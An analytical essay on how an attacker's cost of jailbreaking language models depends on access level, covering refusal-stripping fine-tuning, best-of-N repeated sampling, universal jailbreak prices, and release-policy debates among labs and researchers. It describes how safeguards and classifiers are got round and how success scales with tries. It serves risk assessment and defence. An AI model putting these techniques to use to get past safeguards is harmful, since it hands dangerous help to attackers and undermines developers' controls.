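# How the Kind of Access to an AI Model Changes the Cost of Attacking It

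## Four kinds of access and the costs an attacker faces

A language model is a program that writes text in response to text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with biological weapons or breaking into computer networks. People who want that help anyway look for ways around the refusals. The cost of finding one depends on the model and on what the developer lets outsiders do with it. Some models run only on the developer's computers, and outsiders use them through a website or a programming interface (an API). Anyone can download others and run them on their own computers. Whoever decides how to release a model needs some idea of how much wider access lowers the cost of an attack.

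### Tokens, weights and fine-tuning

Models handle text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. From the text so far a model computes a probability for each token that could come next, software picks one of the likely ones, and the process starts again with that token added. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a guide for programmers, has an example in which a small model sorts news headlines by subject. For a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra, the model gave 97.23% to "Art" and 1.39% to "Sports". An ordinary user would have read the word "Art" and nothing else. (Services usually report the logarithm of the probability, here about −0.028. The raw scores behind the probabilities go by the name of logits.)

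Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly the units of a neural network act on one another. During training, the model processes an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Building a leading model from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers also shape the model's behaviour, including its refusals, through fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller set of examples. Because the same weights hold both the model's knowledge and its refusals, someone who can train them further can try to remove the refusals.

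### What each kind of access allows

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) proposed six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, and Bengio and colleagues now list seven. Neither scheme has a separate level for token probabilities, presumably because most customers have no use for them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which is about attacks rather than release, treats access to token probabilities separately but has no setting for fine-tuning through a service. An account of attacker cost needs separate categories for token probabilities and fine-tuning through a service, which makes four kinds of access in total.

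With **text access**, which many papers call black-box access, the user sends text to a hosted model and gets text back. An attacker can change only the input, but can keep trying until the money runs out or the account is closed. The developer can record every exchange, block some of them, close the account, and retrain the model against known attacks. It can also withdraw the model. An attack on a hosted model will therefore stop working at some point, and the attacker does not know when. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found the update excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). OpenAI's *Deprecations* page promises at least six months' notice before the company retires a generally available model, unless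 safety or compliance concerns require it to act sooner.

**Token-probability access** gives the attacker the model's token probabilities as well as its text. The attacker can still change only the input, but can now get information about how close a failed attempt came to succeeding. Nasr and colleagues define a setting in which the attacker receives scores for every possible token. Commercial services offer less. The interface in OpenAI's guide returned at most five candidates at each position. According to an error message quoted by a user in a thread on the company's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reasoning models (those that write out intermediate steps before they answer) do not support the feature at all. The developer keeps every power it has under text access and can also switch off the probabilities while leaving the rest of the service running.

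In **hosted fine-tuning**, the user uploads examples and the developer trains a private version of the model on them but keeps the weights. The attacker can change the model itself, but only through the examples and the settings the service offers. A successful change carries over to later requests, so the attacker need not disguise each one. The developer can inspect the examples, refuse the job, test the resulting model, filter its traffic and delete it. These controls may not be enough, since several of the tampering studies that Casper and colleagues cite used such services. OpenAI is phasing out this kind of access. Since 7 May 2026, organisations that had never used its self-serve platform have been unable to start, and from 6 January 2027 existing customers will be unable to create new jobs. Versions that customers have already trained will run until OpenAI retires the underlying models.

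With **open weights**, the attacker can read every parameter, watch the model's internal states, and compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input or the weights would change the output. The attacker can also tamper with the model, which here means altering its weights or internal activations, and can repeat any of this without the developer's permission or knowledge. The developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. Hosting platforms can delete a model, which Bengio and colleagues count as a significant barrier for casual users, but copies remain. Casper and colleagues report that gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had more than 3 million downloads a month.

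Running downloaded weights still takes computing infrastructure and technical skill, as Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Release*. An attacker who lacks these can rent the same model from a hosting company, but then has only text access again, and the company can watch and block them. A thief who copies the weights of a closed model gets everything a public download would have given, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025.

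### Which safeguards survive

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes the protections that a hypothetical, diligent developer might put around a hosted model. The model has refusal training. Separate programs called classifiers check each request and answer and block the harmful ones. Customers must prove who they are, so that banned users cannot simply open new accounts, and staff report the worst cases to the authorities. The developer pays for reports of jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to answer what it was trained to refuse), even buying them on black markets when the price is low enough for a novice to afford, and retrains the model and the classifiers every 24 hours. The table also includes filtering the training data, which happens before any of these steps.

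| Safeguard | Text or token-probability access | Hosted fine-tuning | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous material left out of training data | Stays | Stays, though uploads may put some back | Stays until someone trains the knowledge in |
| Refusal training | Stays | Uploads can weaken it | Attacker can remove it |
| Classifiers on requests and answers | Stay | Stay, if the developer runs them on private versions | Attacker leaves them out |
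| Identity checks, account bans, reports to the authorities | Stay | Stay | No account exists |
| Patches | Reach every user | Private versions may need their own | Reach those who choose to install them |
| Withdrawal of the model | Works | Works | Existing copies keep running |

"Stays" means only that the safeguard is present, and it may still be weak. The right-hand column is the firmest part of the table. Casper and colleagues call external filters trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats the security of the weights as a separate line of defence, because many of its other measures against misuse may fail once an attacker has the weights. A downloaded model keeps only the safeguards that the developer has built into its weights. Casper and colleagues judge that enough fine-tuning on enough data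 can undo even these, and they conclude that resistance to tampering can at best make the work onerous. The dispute over open weights is therefore about how onerous that work is for different attackers.

### Adding up the attacker's costs

Attackers pay fees for a hosted model, use computing power and their own or an expert's time, lose accounts when the developer closes them, and run some risk of attracting police attention. Clymer and colleagues measure effort in time. Members of a red team, people whom the developer pays to attack its own system, try to get a set of harmful requests answered. The evaluators plot the number of requests fulfilled against the hours spent, counting account bans as extra hours. Effort can also be measured in money if someone puts a price on the hours. Either measure produces an effort curve, which shows how success changes with effort.

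For comparing kinds of access, a simple sum is enough:

average cost per success = D/n + a × p + f × c

D is the discovery cost, the cost of finding a working attack, and n is the number of successes over which the attacker can spread it. The number of attempts per success is a, and each attempt costs p. The developer flags f of those attempts, and each flag costs the attacker c. Everything after D/n is the repeat cost, the cost of using a known attack once more. A success here is one harmful request with a usable answer, and an attacker would still need to do much more to produce a weapon or break into a system.

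Measured values of D vary widely between models. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, randomly searched combinations of known techniques for universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of test requests in at least one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. In mid-July 2026, finding one cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the team could give only a lower bound on the cost for those models. Costs varied more than a hundredfold across the models tested. These figures assume a toolkit that the team had already built. An attacker who uses the Grok jailbreak to get a hundred answers would spend about 58 cents per answer on finding it.

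Patching limits n, the number of uses. If the developer finds the attack after three successes, the attacker has to recover D from those three. On open weights, n has no limit, and someone else may already have covered D. Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models in circulation that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable the safeguards, and a newcomer only has to download one. People also share jailbreaks for hosted models, but each new user makes the developer more likely to notice.

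Invented figures show how much the last term can matter. Suppose an attempt costs 2 cents, a success takes five attempts, and one of the five trips a classifier and loses the attacker an account that costs $20 to replace. Each success then costs 10 cents for the attempts and $20 for the account. If the same attacker runs a downloaded model alone, no one else sees the requests or can flag them, so f is zero and the last term disappears. That leaves 10 cents per success, now spent on electricity and hardware, though the price p will also change and could well rise for a large model. The attacker may still be noticed elsewhere, such as when buying materials, but not through using the model.

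The risk of arrest is also part of c, and it is hard to express in dollars. Two attackers with the same budget may weigh it quite differently, so any dollar figure for the last term is less reliable than the rest of the sum.

### Work factor, and why a success rate needs a budget

This sum is an estimate of what computer security has long called the work factor, the effort needed to break a system. A system counts as secure if breaking it takes more effort than its likely attackers can make. For example, a password of four lower-case letters has 26⁴, or 456,976, possibilities. An attacker whose access only allows typing in guesses, at one every five seconds, needs about 26 days to try them all. If the access lets a machine test a million guesses a second, trying them all takes less than half a second.

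The only way to estimate how much work a jailbreak takes is to have people or programs attack the model and record the time and other resources they use. For a password, one can estimate the work in advance by counting the possibilities, but a jailbreak attacker is looking for a flaw, and nobody knows how many flaws there are.

Most studies have instead recorded the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests on which an attack succeeds. Where each request may have several tries, ASR@N is the share that succeeds within N of them. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) object in *Risk Under Pressure* that this treats all attacks as if they took the same effort. If an attack always succeeds on the first try against one model and on the tenth against another, both models have an ASR@10 of 100%. In their own measurements, which they plot as risk-compute curves, three attacks on an 8-billion-parameter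 model without safety training all reached 100% within ten steps. But by the point where half the requests had succeeded, the attack that needed the least computing had used an average of 9.2 trillion operations per request, and the one that needed the most had used 59.3 trillion.

An ASR alone also doesn't show how successes are distributed across requests, which affects the value of a in the sum. Suppose the ASR is 50%. If the model answers any given request on half of all tries, an attacker needs two tries on average. If it always answers half the requests and never answers the others, retrying a refused one wastes money.

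Nasr and colleagues deliberately give their attackers ample computing power because they are testing whether a defence works at all. They warn against mistaking expense for security, since a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours has none of the hardness of good cryptography. That seems right for a researcher announcing a new defence. A release decision, though, concerns particular attackers, and for that purpose Ehghaghi and colleagues make the better argument, that making attacks expensive could be as protective as making them fail more often. The novice in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues has less than $30,000 and little or no relevant experience. A day on a cluster is a trivial expense for a government but may be a real obstacle for that novice, perhaps more because of the skill required than the rental cost.

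## Four views on how attacker cost should shape release

Most people in the debate over release agree that safeguards stop some attackers but not all. They disagree about how much cost a safeguard must add, and for which attackers, before a developer can rely on it. The companies that host the most capable models think that layers of safeguards can make misuse expensive enough to justify releasing a model with dangerous abilities. Researchers at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation in Berkeley, would judge a model that outsiders can fine-tune as if it had no safeguards. A group led by Stephen Casper of MIT is looking for ways for developers to make open weights harder to misuse before publishing them. Many defenders of open weights weigh the benefits of openness against the harm a release would add to what people can already do.

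### From GPT-2 to degrees of access

The current argument over release dates from February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a much smaller version. The company feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions in steps over nine months, checking for misuse between steps, and published the full model in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. By then Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, had already published a replica. People still argue about whether a delay gives anyone time to prepare, and whether withholding a model matters when someone else can supply a similar one.

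OpenAI kept the weights of the next model, GPT-3, private and offered access through an API from 2020. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) proposed this approach for AI systems generally. The developer keeps the system and controls, by technical and bureaucratic means, what each user can do with it, so that people can use the safe capabilities while the dangerous ones stay out of general reach. A year later Solaiman, who had led OpenAI's report on the staged release of GPT-2, published the six-level scale of access. The habit of treating models as either open or closed has lasted, and Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) were still arguing against it in *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Centre for Future Generations.

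### Making misuse of a hosted model expensive

A safeguard on one company's model may be worth having even if it only delays access to an ability until an open model matches it a few months later. Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, explains why in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The paper distinguishes the frontier (the best models at any given time) from a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid. Training a frontier model keeps getting more expensive, but the cost of reaching any fixed level falls fast. An ability that once required a world-class computing cluster may need only a good gaming chip a couple of years later. Keeping a fixed ability away from terrorists for good would mean watching ever more people and machines, and would work less and less well.

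Toner would rather use the **adaptation buffer**, the period when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do but attackers cannot yet do it. Governments and companies can spend that time securing infrastructure, screening orders for synthetic DNA or stockpiling protective equipment. They can also lengthen it by holding capable models back for a while or by forecasting dangerous abilities sooner.

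The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* applies this idea to safeguards. The institute, a government body that tests leading models, thinks it is very difficult to ensure that every model at a given capability level has good defences. But it argues that strong defences on the most capable and most widely used models can still delay the point at which misuse becomes easy and common. Its tests give some reason to think defences can be strong enough to do this. With two models released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to get a universal jailbreak for biological misuse working on one and more than 7 hours on the other. Across models, robustness was almost unrelated to general ability (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes it mainly to the effort and resources developers invest, so a developer can strengthen its safeguards to some extent by investing more. However,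 the institute found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested. The 7-hour figure also comes from one model in one of the most heavily defended subjects, and testers often had a much easier time outside biology.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) considers the company's own models and their possible use in making chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its argument starts from what an attacker needs. Someone without expert training would need help with dozens of questions over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that works once is of little use. The jailbreak has to work across the whole subject without making the answers much worse. Anthropic expected a publicly known jailbreak of this quality to exist on no more than one day in every five to ten, because it pays for reports of jailbreaks, has contractors watch the black markets, and retrains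 its classifiers when it learns of a new one. An attacker relying on a private jailbreak would have to find or buy it well before the bounty hunters found it. In the previous section's sum, Anthropic is trying to keep n, the number of uses, below what a weapons project requires.

All this depends on the attacker needing help for a long time. A person who could prepare every question in advance might ask them all in one successful day. Anthropic says it is not confident about how likely this is, and concedes that its protection is weaker against projects that need only a little guidance.

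Anthropic thought it infeasible to put confident numbers on these risks. Clymer and colleagues show how a developer might still try, using what they call an uplift model. The model combines a curve showing a novice's chance of success after a given amount of work with an estimate of how long novices would keep trying. Safeguards use up some of that time. In an invented example, 100 people a year would attempt some large-scale harm, and 90 would give up after three months and 10 after a year.

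| | Chance for those who stop at 3 months | Chance for those who stop at 12 months | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.1% | 1% | 0.19 |
| Model without safeguards | 1% | 5% | 1.40 |
| Model whose safeguards take 2 months to evade | 0.2% | 4.5% | 0.63 |

The safeguards prevent 0.77 successes a year, and 0.72 of these would have come from the people who give up early. The two months barely deter someone who can spend a year. Safeguards of this kind work on impatient attackers, and the companies do not claim much more. Looking back on its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its safeguards to what its models can do, Anthropic wrote that one company alone would probably find it difficult or impossible to make models highly robust against misuse by states.

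OpenAI has taken this approach furthest. Its *Preparedness Framework* bars it from deploying a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. In September 2026 it released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the next level, "Critical", for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) bases the case for release on refusal training, classifiers, later analysis of suspicious use, stricter behaviour towards risky accounts, and limits on who gets the most advanced cyber abilities. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is also the most capable model the company has deployed broadly, so the tightest limits apply to one set of abilities and most customers can use the rest. In OpenAI's tests with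 cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave no attacker budget with these figures, so they don't show how much more an attacker would now have to spend.

Hosting also lets a developer correct mistakes. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government put export controls on it. The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past the model's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had not promised to prevent this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the company aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to catch the successful ones through monitoring. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone, trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than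 99% of cases, and restored access on 1 July (Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Nobody could have withdrawn the model and added the classifier for all users if the weights had been published. The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests, a burden on honest users that isn't counted in the cost of an attack.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in mid-2026 that the best open models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. Toner's buffer may be longer than this gap because it starts earlier, when defenders can first foresee an ability. Half a year is enough time to patch a lot of software, but probably not to rework the security of a country's infrastructure. Toner accepts that the buffer may be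 too short to prevent great damage, but still prefers using it to trying to restrict access permanently.

### The "evil twin" of a model that outsiders can train

The case for hosted safeguards assumes that getting past them takes attackers some time, effort or money. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), written mostly at FAR.AI, argues that this assumption fails once outsiders can train the model, whether on downloaded weights or through a hosted service. According to the paper, anyone who releases such a model also releases its "evil twin", which has the same abilities and will use them for anyone and any purpose.

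A jailbreak prompt does not change the model, takes effort to write, and often makes the model's answers worse. Fine-tuning can remove the refusals and leave the model's abilities intact, and it would still work even if developers found a perfect defence against jailbreak prompts. A hosted service can screen the training examples that customers upload, but an attacker needs to get only one harmful set through, and most of the examples in that set can be innocent. Murphy and colleagues tested fine-tuning attacks on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the fine-tuned versions complied with nearly any harmful request. No method of building refusals into the weights so that training cannot remove them had proved robust when they wrote.

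They therefore want developers to find out what a model can do without its refusals before they release any version that others can fine-tune. The developer should then have to show that the model could not cause severe harm even if every safeguard failed, as Murphy and colleagues think is likely. Writers on safety cases call this an inability argument. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues cannot make this argument because its model can already help with large-scale harm, so it must rely on its safeguards. By FAR.AI's standard, that developer might still sell text access, but it could not publish the weights or let customers train the model. On this reading, the two positions are largely compatible, and Anthropic moves partway towards FAR.AI's by listing fine-tuning among the new forms of access that would require it to reassess its safeguards before offering them.

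A major advantage of the rule is that nobody has to estimate an effort curve, because it treats the cost of getting past the safeguards as zero for every attacker. This is nearly true for open weights once somebody has shared a copy with the refusals removed. It fits hosted fine-tuning less well, because the developer still controls the private version. The obstacles that Murphy and colleagues consider are mainly limits on the training data.

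The rule also depends heavily on the capability tests. A model that cannot cause severe harm at release may become able to later, when people build better tools around it. The UK AI Security Institute spent two weeks improving the instructions and software around one leading model and raised its score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points, without changing the model. A developer that hosts its models can repeat the tests and reverse its decision, but one that has published the weights cannot withdraw them. An argument for open weights based on a model's inability to cause severe harm therefore needs a wide margin.

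### Making weights harder to misuse before release

If developers followed FAR.AI's rule strictly, they could publish only the weights of models that are harmless in anyone's hands. Casper and colleagues ask whether anything can be done about the others. They point out that open models have trailed the best closed ones by months, and that closed developers report their own models are approaching critical risk thresholds, so open models may soon cross the same thresholds. Researchers know much less about defending open models than hosted ones. Casper and colleagues also want to preserve the benefits of open models. For example, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model, independent researchers could do safety research on a system close to the frontier.

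They set out 16 unsolved technical problems, leaving aside safeguards that a user can simply switch off. Some of the problems concern training data. A model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, and that knowledge is hard to remove later, so it may be better to leave dangerous material out from the start. This approach has had mixed results so far. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found it effective for open models of proteins, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. Other problems concern training methods that make tampering harder, and evaluations in which testers tamper with the model before release to see what a malicious user could get out of it.

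The remaining problems concern the release itself and what follows. A developer can offer partial access first, watch for unexpected uses, and change its safeguards or plans before publishing the weights. The staged release of GPT-2 followed the same idea, but here the early stage can take place on the developer's own computers, where it can still withdraw the model. After publication, methods for tracing a model's origin and how people have modified it would at least show what became of the weights.

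None of this would satisfy Murphy and colleagues, who ask for a model that stays safe when every safeguard fails. Casper and colleagues also expect determined tampering to succeed, but they would measure how much work it takes and try to increase it. Kellin Pelrine of FAR.AI co-wrote both papers, and Rishi Bommasani, a lead author on the marginal-risk framework, also co-wrote the paper on open weights, so these groups are hardly hostile to each other.

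Sharing weakens the case for hardening models against tampering. If one capable person pays $50,000 to remove a model's safeguards and passes the result to 5,000 others, the cost comes to $10 each. A developer therefore has to make tampering too expensive for the most capable person who is willing to share. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model may work better than training it to refuse. A tamperer can restore refused answers just by undoing the refusal training, but to restore missing knowledge, someone has to collect dangerous material and be able to tell whether the model has learned it correctly. Fewer people can do that, and some of them would have reasons not to publish the result.

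### Marginal risk and the benefits of openness

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, complained that warnings about open weights often lacked a comparison. A model that explains how to do something harmful adds little if a search engine already turns up the same explanation. They proposed to judge open models by their **marginal risk**, the harm they add beyond what people could do with closed models and other existing technology, and they gave six steps for assessing it:

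1. Name the threat: who would do what, and to whom.
2. Estimate how large the risk is without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Gather evidence of what open models add.
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

When they checked earlier studies of misuse against this list, they found most of them incomplete. They concluded that the marginal risk of many threats was still unknown, not that it was small. They judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, and the evidence there has since become more worrying. Casper and colleagues report that modified open image models are now the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

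The US government adopted much of this reasoning in July 2024, when the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The report found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It advised the government to collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act.

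Open models also have benefits. Kapoor and colleagues argued that they spread the power to decide what a model may do, speed up science, let outsiders inspect the technology and counteract market concentration. The UK AI Security Institute, one of the bodies most concerned with the risks, has called open-weight systems "the lifeblood of open research and innovation in AI". In its 2026 study of the cyber gap, it adds that an organisation can run an open model without sending data to the provider, and can depend on it because nobody can change or withdraw it.

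The suspension of Fable 5 supports that last point. One government issued an order about foreign users, and because Anthropic had no reliable way to tell who was foreign, every customer in the world lost the model for almost three weeks. Writing during the suspension, the Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) recognised that the lag between closed and open models could give defenders time to prepare, but asked who counts as a defender. Anthropic first restored Mythos 5, the version of the model with fewer safeguards, to a set of American organisations. A European bank outside such a programme has to wait for an open model of the same ability, which attackers will get on the same day. The adaptation buffer is therefore much less attractive to organisations in that position than to those in Washington or London.

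Companies with closed models use marginal risk too. In June 2026 Anthropic defended Fable 5 by pointing out that several less capable models could also find the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report. Soon afterwards it published a draft scale for jailbreak severity, which gives the lowest rating to any jailbreak that takes the attacker no further than existing tools, however reliably it works. The last step in Clymer and colleagues' uplift model is likewise to subtract the risk that already existed.

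Much depends on what counts as "existing", though. Anthropic's 2025 report measured harm against a world where attackers had only 2023 tools, while its jailbreak scale uses the tools available on the day of the assessment. A moving baseline can let a large risk build up through small increases. If each of five releases raises the risk by 10% and the limit for a single release is 15%, all five pass and the risk grows by 61%. A fixed baseline avoids this, but it would also stop developers from publishing what anyone can already download, which protects no one. The moving baseline seems right for deciding whether to withhold a particular model. Governments also need the fixed one to see how far the danger has grown and what other defences it calls for.

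### The facts on which the choice turns

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much independence is worth. Much of the rest is about quantities that researchers can measure, most of which are part of the attacker's cost calculation.

One is the number of attempts and hours an attacker needs with text access. If a few dozen easy attempts get most harmful requests answered, the companies' safeguards delay attackers very little, and FAR.AI's rule is too lenient, because an attacker would hardly need fine-tuning. The published figures are hard to reconcile unless safeguards differ greatly between models and subjects. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in its second update, put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at about half within ten attempts, while the UK institute's expert needed 7 hours.

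How much monitoring adds to an attacker's costs depends on the chance of being flagged, the cost of each flag, and how many times an attack can be used before it is patched. Anthropic gives monitoring a lot of weight in its argument, which is justified if attackers need help for months and cannot easily replace a closed account. If they can get what they need in an afternoon, a classifier that catches them the next day adds nothing to their costs, although it may still help the police.

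Release decisions also depend on how much richer access to a hosted model lowers the attacker's cost. If token probabilities or hosted fine-tuning lower it only a little, a developer can sell them as ordinary features with some screening. If hosted fine-tuning lowers it to the price of a training job, as Murphy and colleagues believe, the developer should treat it like open weights in any release decision and offer it only to customers it has reason to trust.

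The decision to release open weights depends mainly on how much computing power, data and skill it takes to undo the best hardening, and on whether people share the results. A method that withstands a few hours of fine-tuning will deter some hobbyists, but to change a decision about a dangerous model, it would have to withstand months of work by a well-equipped group, even as computing gets cheaper.

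Finally, attackers can choose among models. What they pay is the lowest cost on offer:

attacker's cost = the smallest average cost per success among the models that can do the job

If a successful attack costs $500 on a well-protected hosted model and 10 cents on an open model that is good enough for the purpose, raising the hosted cost to $1,000 changes nothing for an attacker who knows about the open model. The hosted safeguards then protect very little, and releasing another open model of the same quality adds very little risk. By the same rule, hosted safeguards are most valuable when no open model can do the job, and the first developer to publish weights at that level adds the most risk. But the rule assumes that attackers know which models would work and are willing to switch, and a novice may use the chatbot they already have.

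## How success grows with repeated attempts through a text interface

An attacker with text access can improve the odds of success by repeating a request. A language model's output is partly random, and small changes in a request can change the answer, so a model that refuses 99 times may comply on the hundredth. The number of tries needed varies greatly by request, with some succeeding almost immediately and others still failing after thousands of tries.

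### Best-of-N sampling

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, automated this kind of persistence. Their program sent a model randomly altered versions of one harmful request until it got a harmful answer or ran out of tries. It did not use failed attempts to guide later ones. The team used 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and allowed 10,000 tries for each. GPT-4o answered 89% of the requests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 78%. Sonnet had answered only 0.6% when asked once with the requests unaltered. People checked every answer that the automated judge had flagged as harmful, though they also counted partial answers as successes. Newer models have since replaced these two, but the published version of the paper adds that the method also worked on o1, an early reasoning model.

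More than half of the successes on each model came within the first 100 of 10,000 tries per request. After 100 tries, the attack success rate was 41% on Sonnet and 50% on GPT-4o, where the run cost $9. The next 9,900 tries raised it to 78% on Sonnet and 89% on GPT-4o.

Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law to these curves:

−log(ASR@N) = a × N^(−b)

The constants a and b differ between models. When the ASR is close to 100%, −log(ASR) nearly equals the share of requests still unanswered, so under this formula that share shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold increase in tries. Curves fitted to the first 1,000 tries predicted the final ASR with an average error of 4.6 percentage points across text, image and audio attacks. The forecasts were consistently too low where the final ASR was high.

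An attacker can reuse little from such a success. When the team resent a successful text, it worked only about 30% of the time, and each text is a version of one particular request, so the attacker has to start over for the next request. In the cost sum from the first section, the discovery cost D is close to zero, and the total depends almost entirely on a, the number of attempts per success. Skill can still lower a. By combining random variation with another known technique, the team cut the attempts needed to reach a 74% success rate on Sonnet from 6,000 to 274.

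### Why unequal requests give a power law

If each attempt at a single request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially as N grows. When p is 1%, the chance that every attempt has failed is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, reanalyzed the Best-of-N data and found that each request did behave this way. The average over all requests falls much more slowly because it mixes requests with very different values of p. Suppose half the requests in a test set have p = 10%, a quarter have 1%, an eighth have 0.1%, and so on.

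| Tries per request | Requests still unanswered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 65% |
| 100 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 8% |

Each tenfold increase in tries gets one more group of requests answered, and the next group is half the size. The unanswered share therefore halves with each tenfold increase, which is a power law, even though failures within each group fall exponentially. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, in general, a power law with exponent b appears when the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1) and, under mild conditions, only then.

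Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this into a forecasting method. They assume that the values of p follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1). A small α piles requests up near zero, where they almost never succeed, and a large β makes easy requests rare. ASR@N is one minus the average chance that all N tries fail. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)^N gives another Beta curve, with β + N in place of β, so the average has an exact form:

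average of (1 − p)^N = [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] × [Γ(β+N)/Γ(α+β+N)]

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. When N is large, the second ratio is very close to N^(−α), which leaves

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

The exponent α alone determines how quickly failures become rarer with more tries, and β affects only the constant in front. Feng and colleagues report an approximation error of under about 1% from 20 tries onwards in the range where most of the attacks they studied fell.

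### Forecasting from a hundred tries

An evaluator who has measured the ASR after n tries can do without the constant. Dividing the formula for N tries by the same formula for n tries cancels it:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

An attack with an ASR of 40% after 100 tries and an α of 0.3 would leave 0.6 × 0.1^0.3, or about 30%, of requests unanswered after 1,000 tries, for an ASR of 70%. After 10,000 tries the ASR would be 85%. Halving the remaining failures takes about ten times as many tries (2^(1/0.3)), and reaching 95% would take some 400,000 tries per request. With an α of 0.6, it would take only about 6,300, so an evaluator who gets α wrong can badly misjudge the budget an attacker needs. (A larger α means faster growth, although one sentence in the paper has this reversed.) An α of 0.3 is realistic for the models of 2024, since the two GPT-4o figures above correspond to about 0.33.

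In the same example, later answers cost more. Suppose an attacker has 100 requests, pays 2 cents a try as in the first section's example, and stops working on a request once the model answers it. The first 40 answers take at most 250 tries each, or $5 per answer. The next 30 take about 1,150 tries each, or $23 per answer, and the 15 after that take about 11,500 tries each, or $230 per answer. These figures exclude what the attacker loses by being flagged.

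An attacker who will accept any harmful answers can stop after getting the ones that take few tries, but someone running a weapons project of the kind Anthropic worries about needs answers to particular questions, some of which may take many. Switching to another model may not help much. Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by how many tries they took and found that the rankings for different models were mostly similar, with correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8.

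Feng and colleagues tested their forecasts on the same 159 requests, using three attack methods, two target models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) and two automated judges. From 100 tries per request, they predicted ASR@1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. (The paper's results table supports this figure, although its introduction gives 1.25.) The usual method, which uses each request's observed success rate as its true rate, was off by 12.04 points because it treats a request with no success in 100 tries as one that can never succeed. For random variation against GPT-4.1-mini, the actual ASR@1,000 was 92.6% by one judge. The usual method predicted 77.2%, and Feng and colleagues' method predicted 89.4%.

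Their data also show that the success rate on the first try is a poor guide to which attack is more dangerous. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random variation had a lower success rate than an attack by a specially trained model after one try, but a higher one after fifteen.

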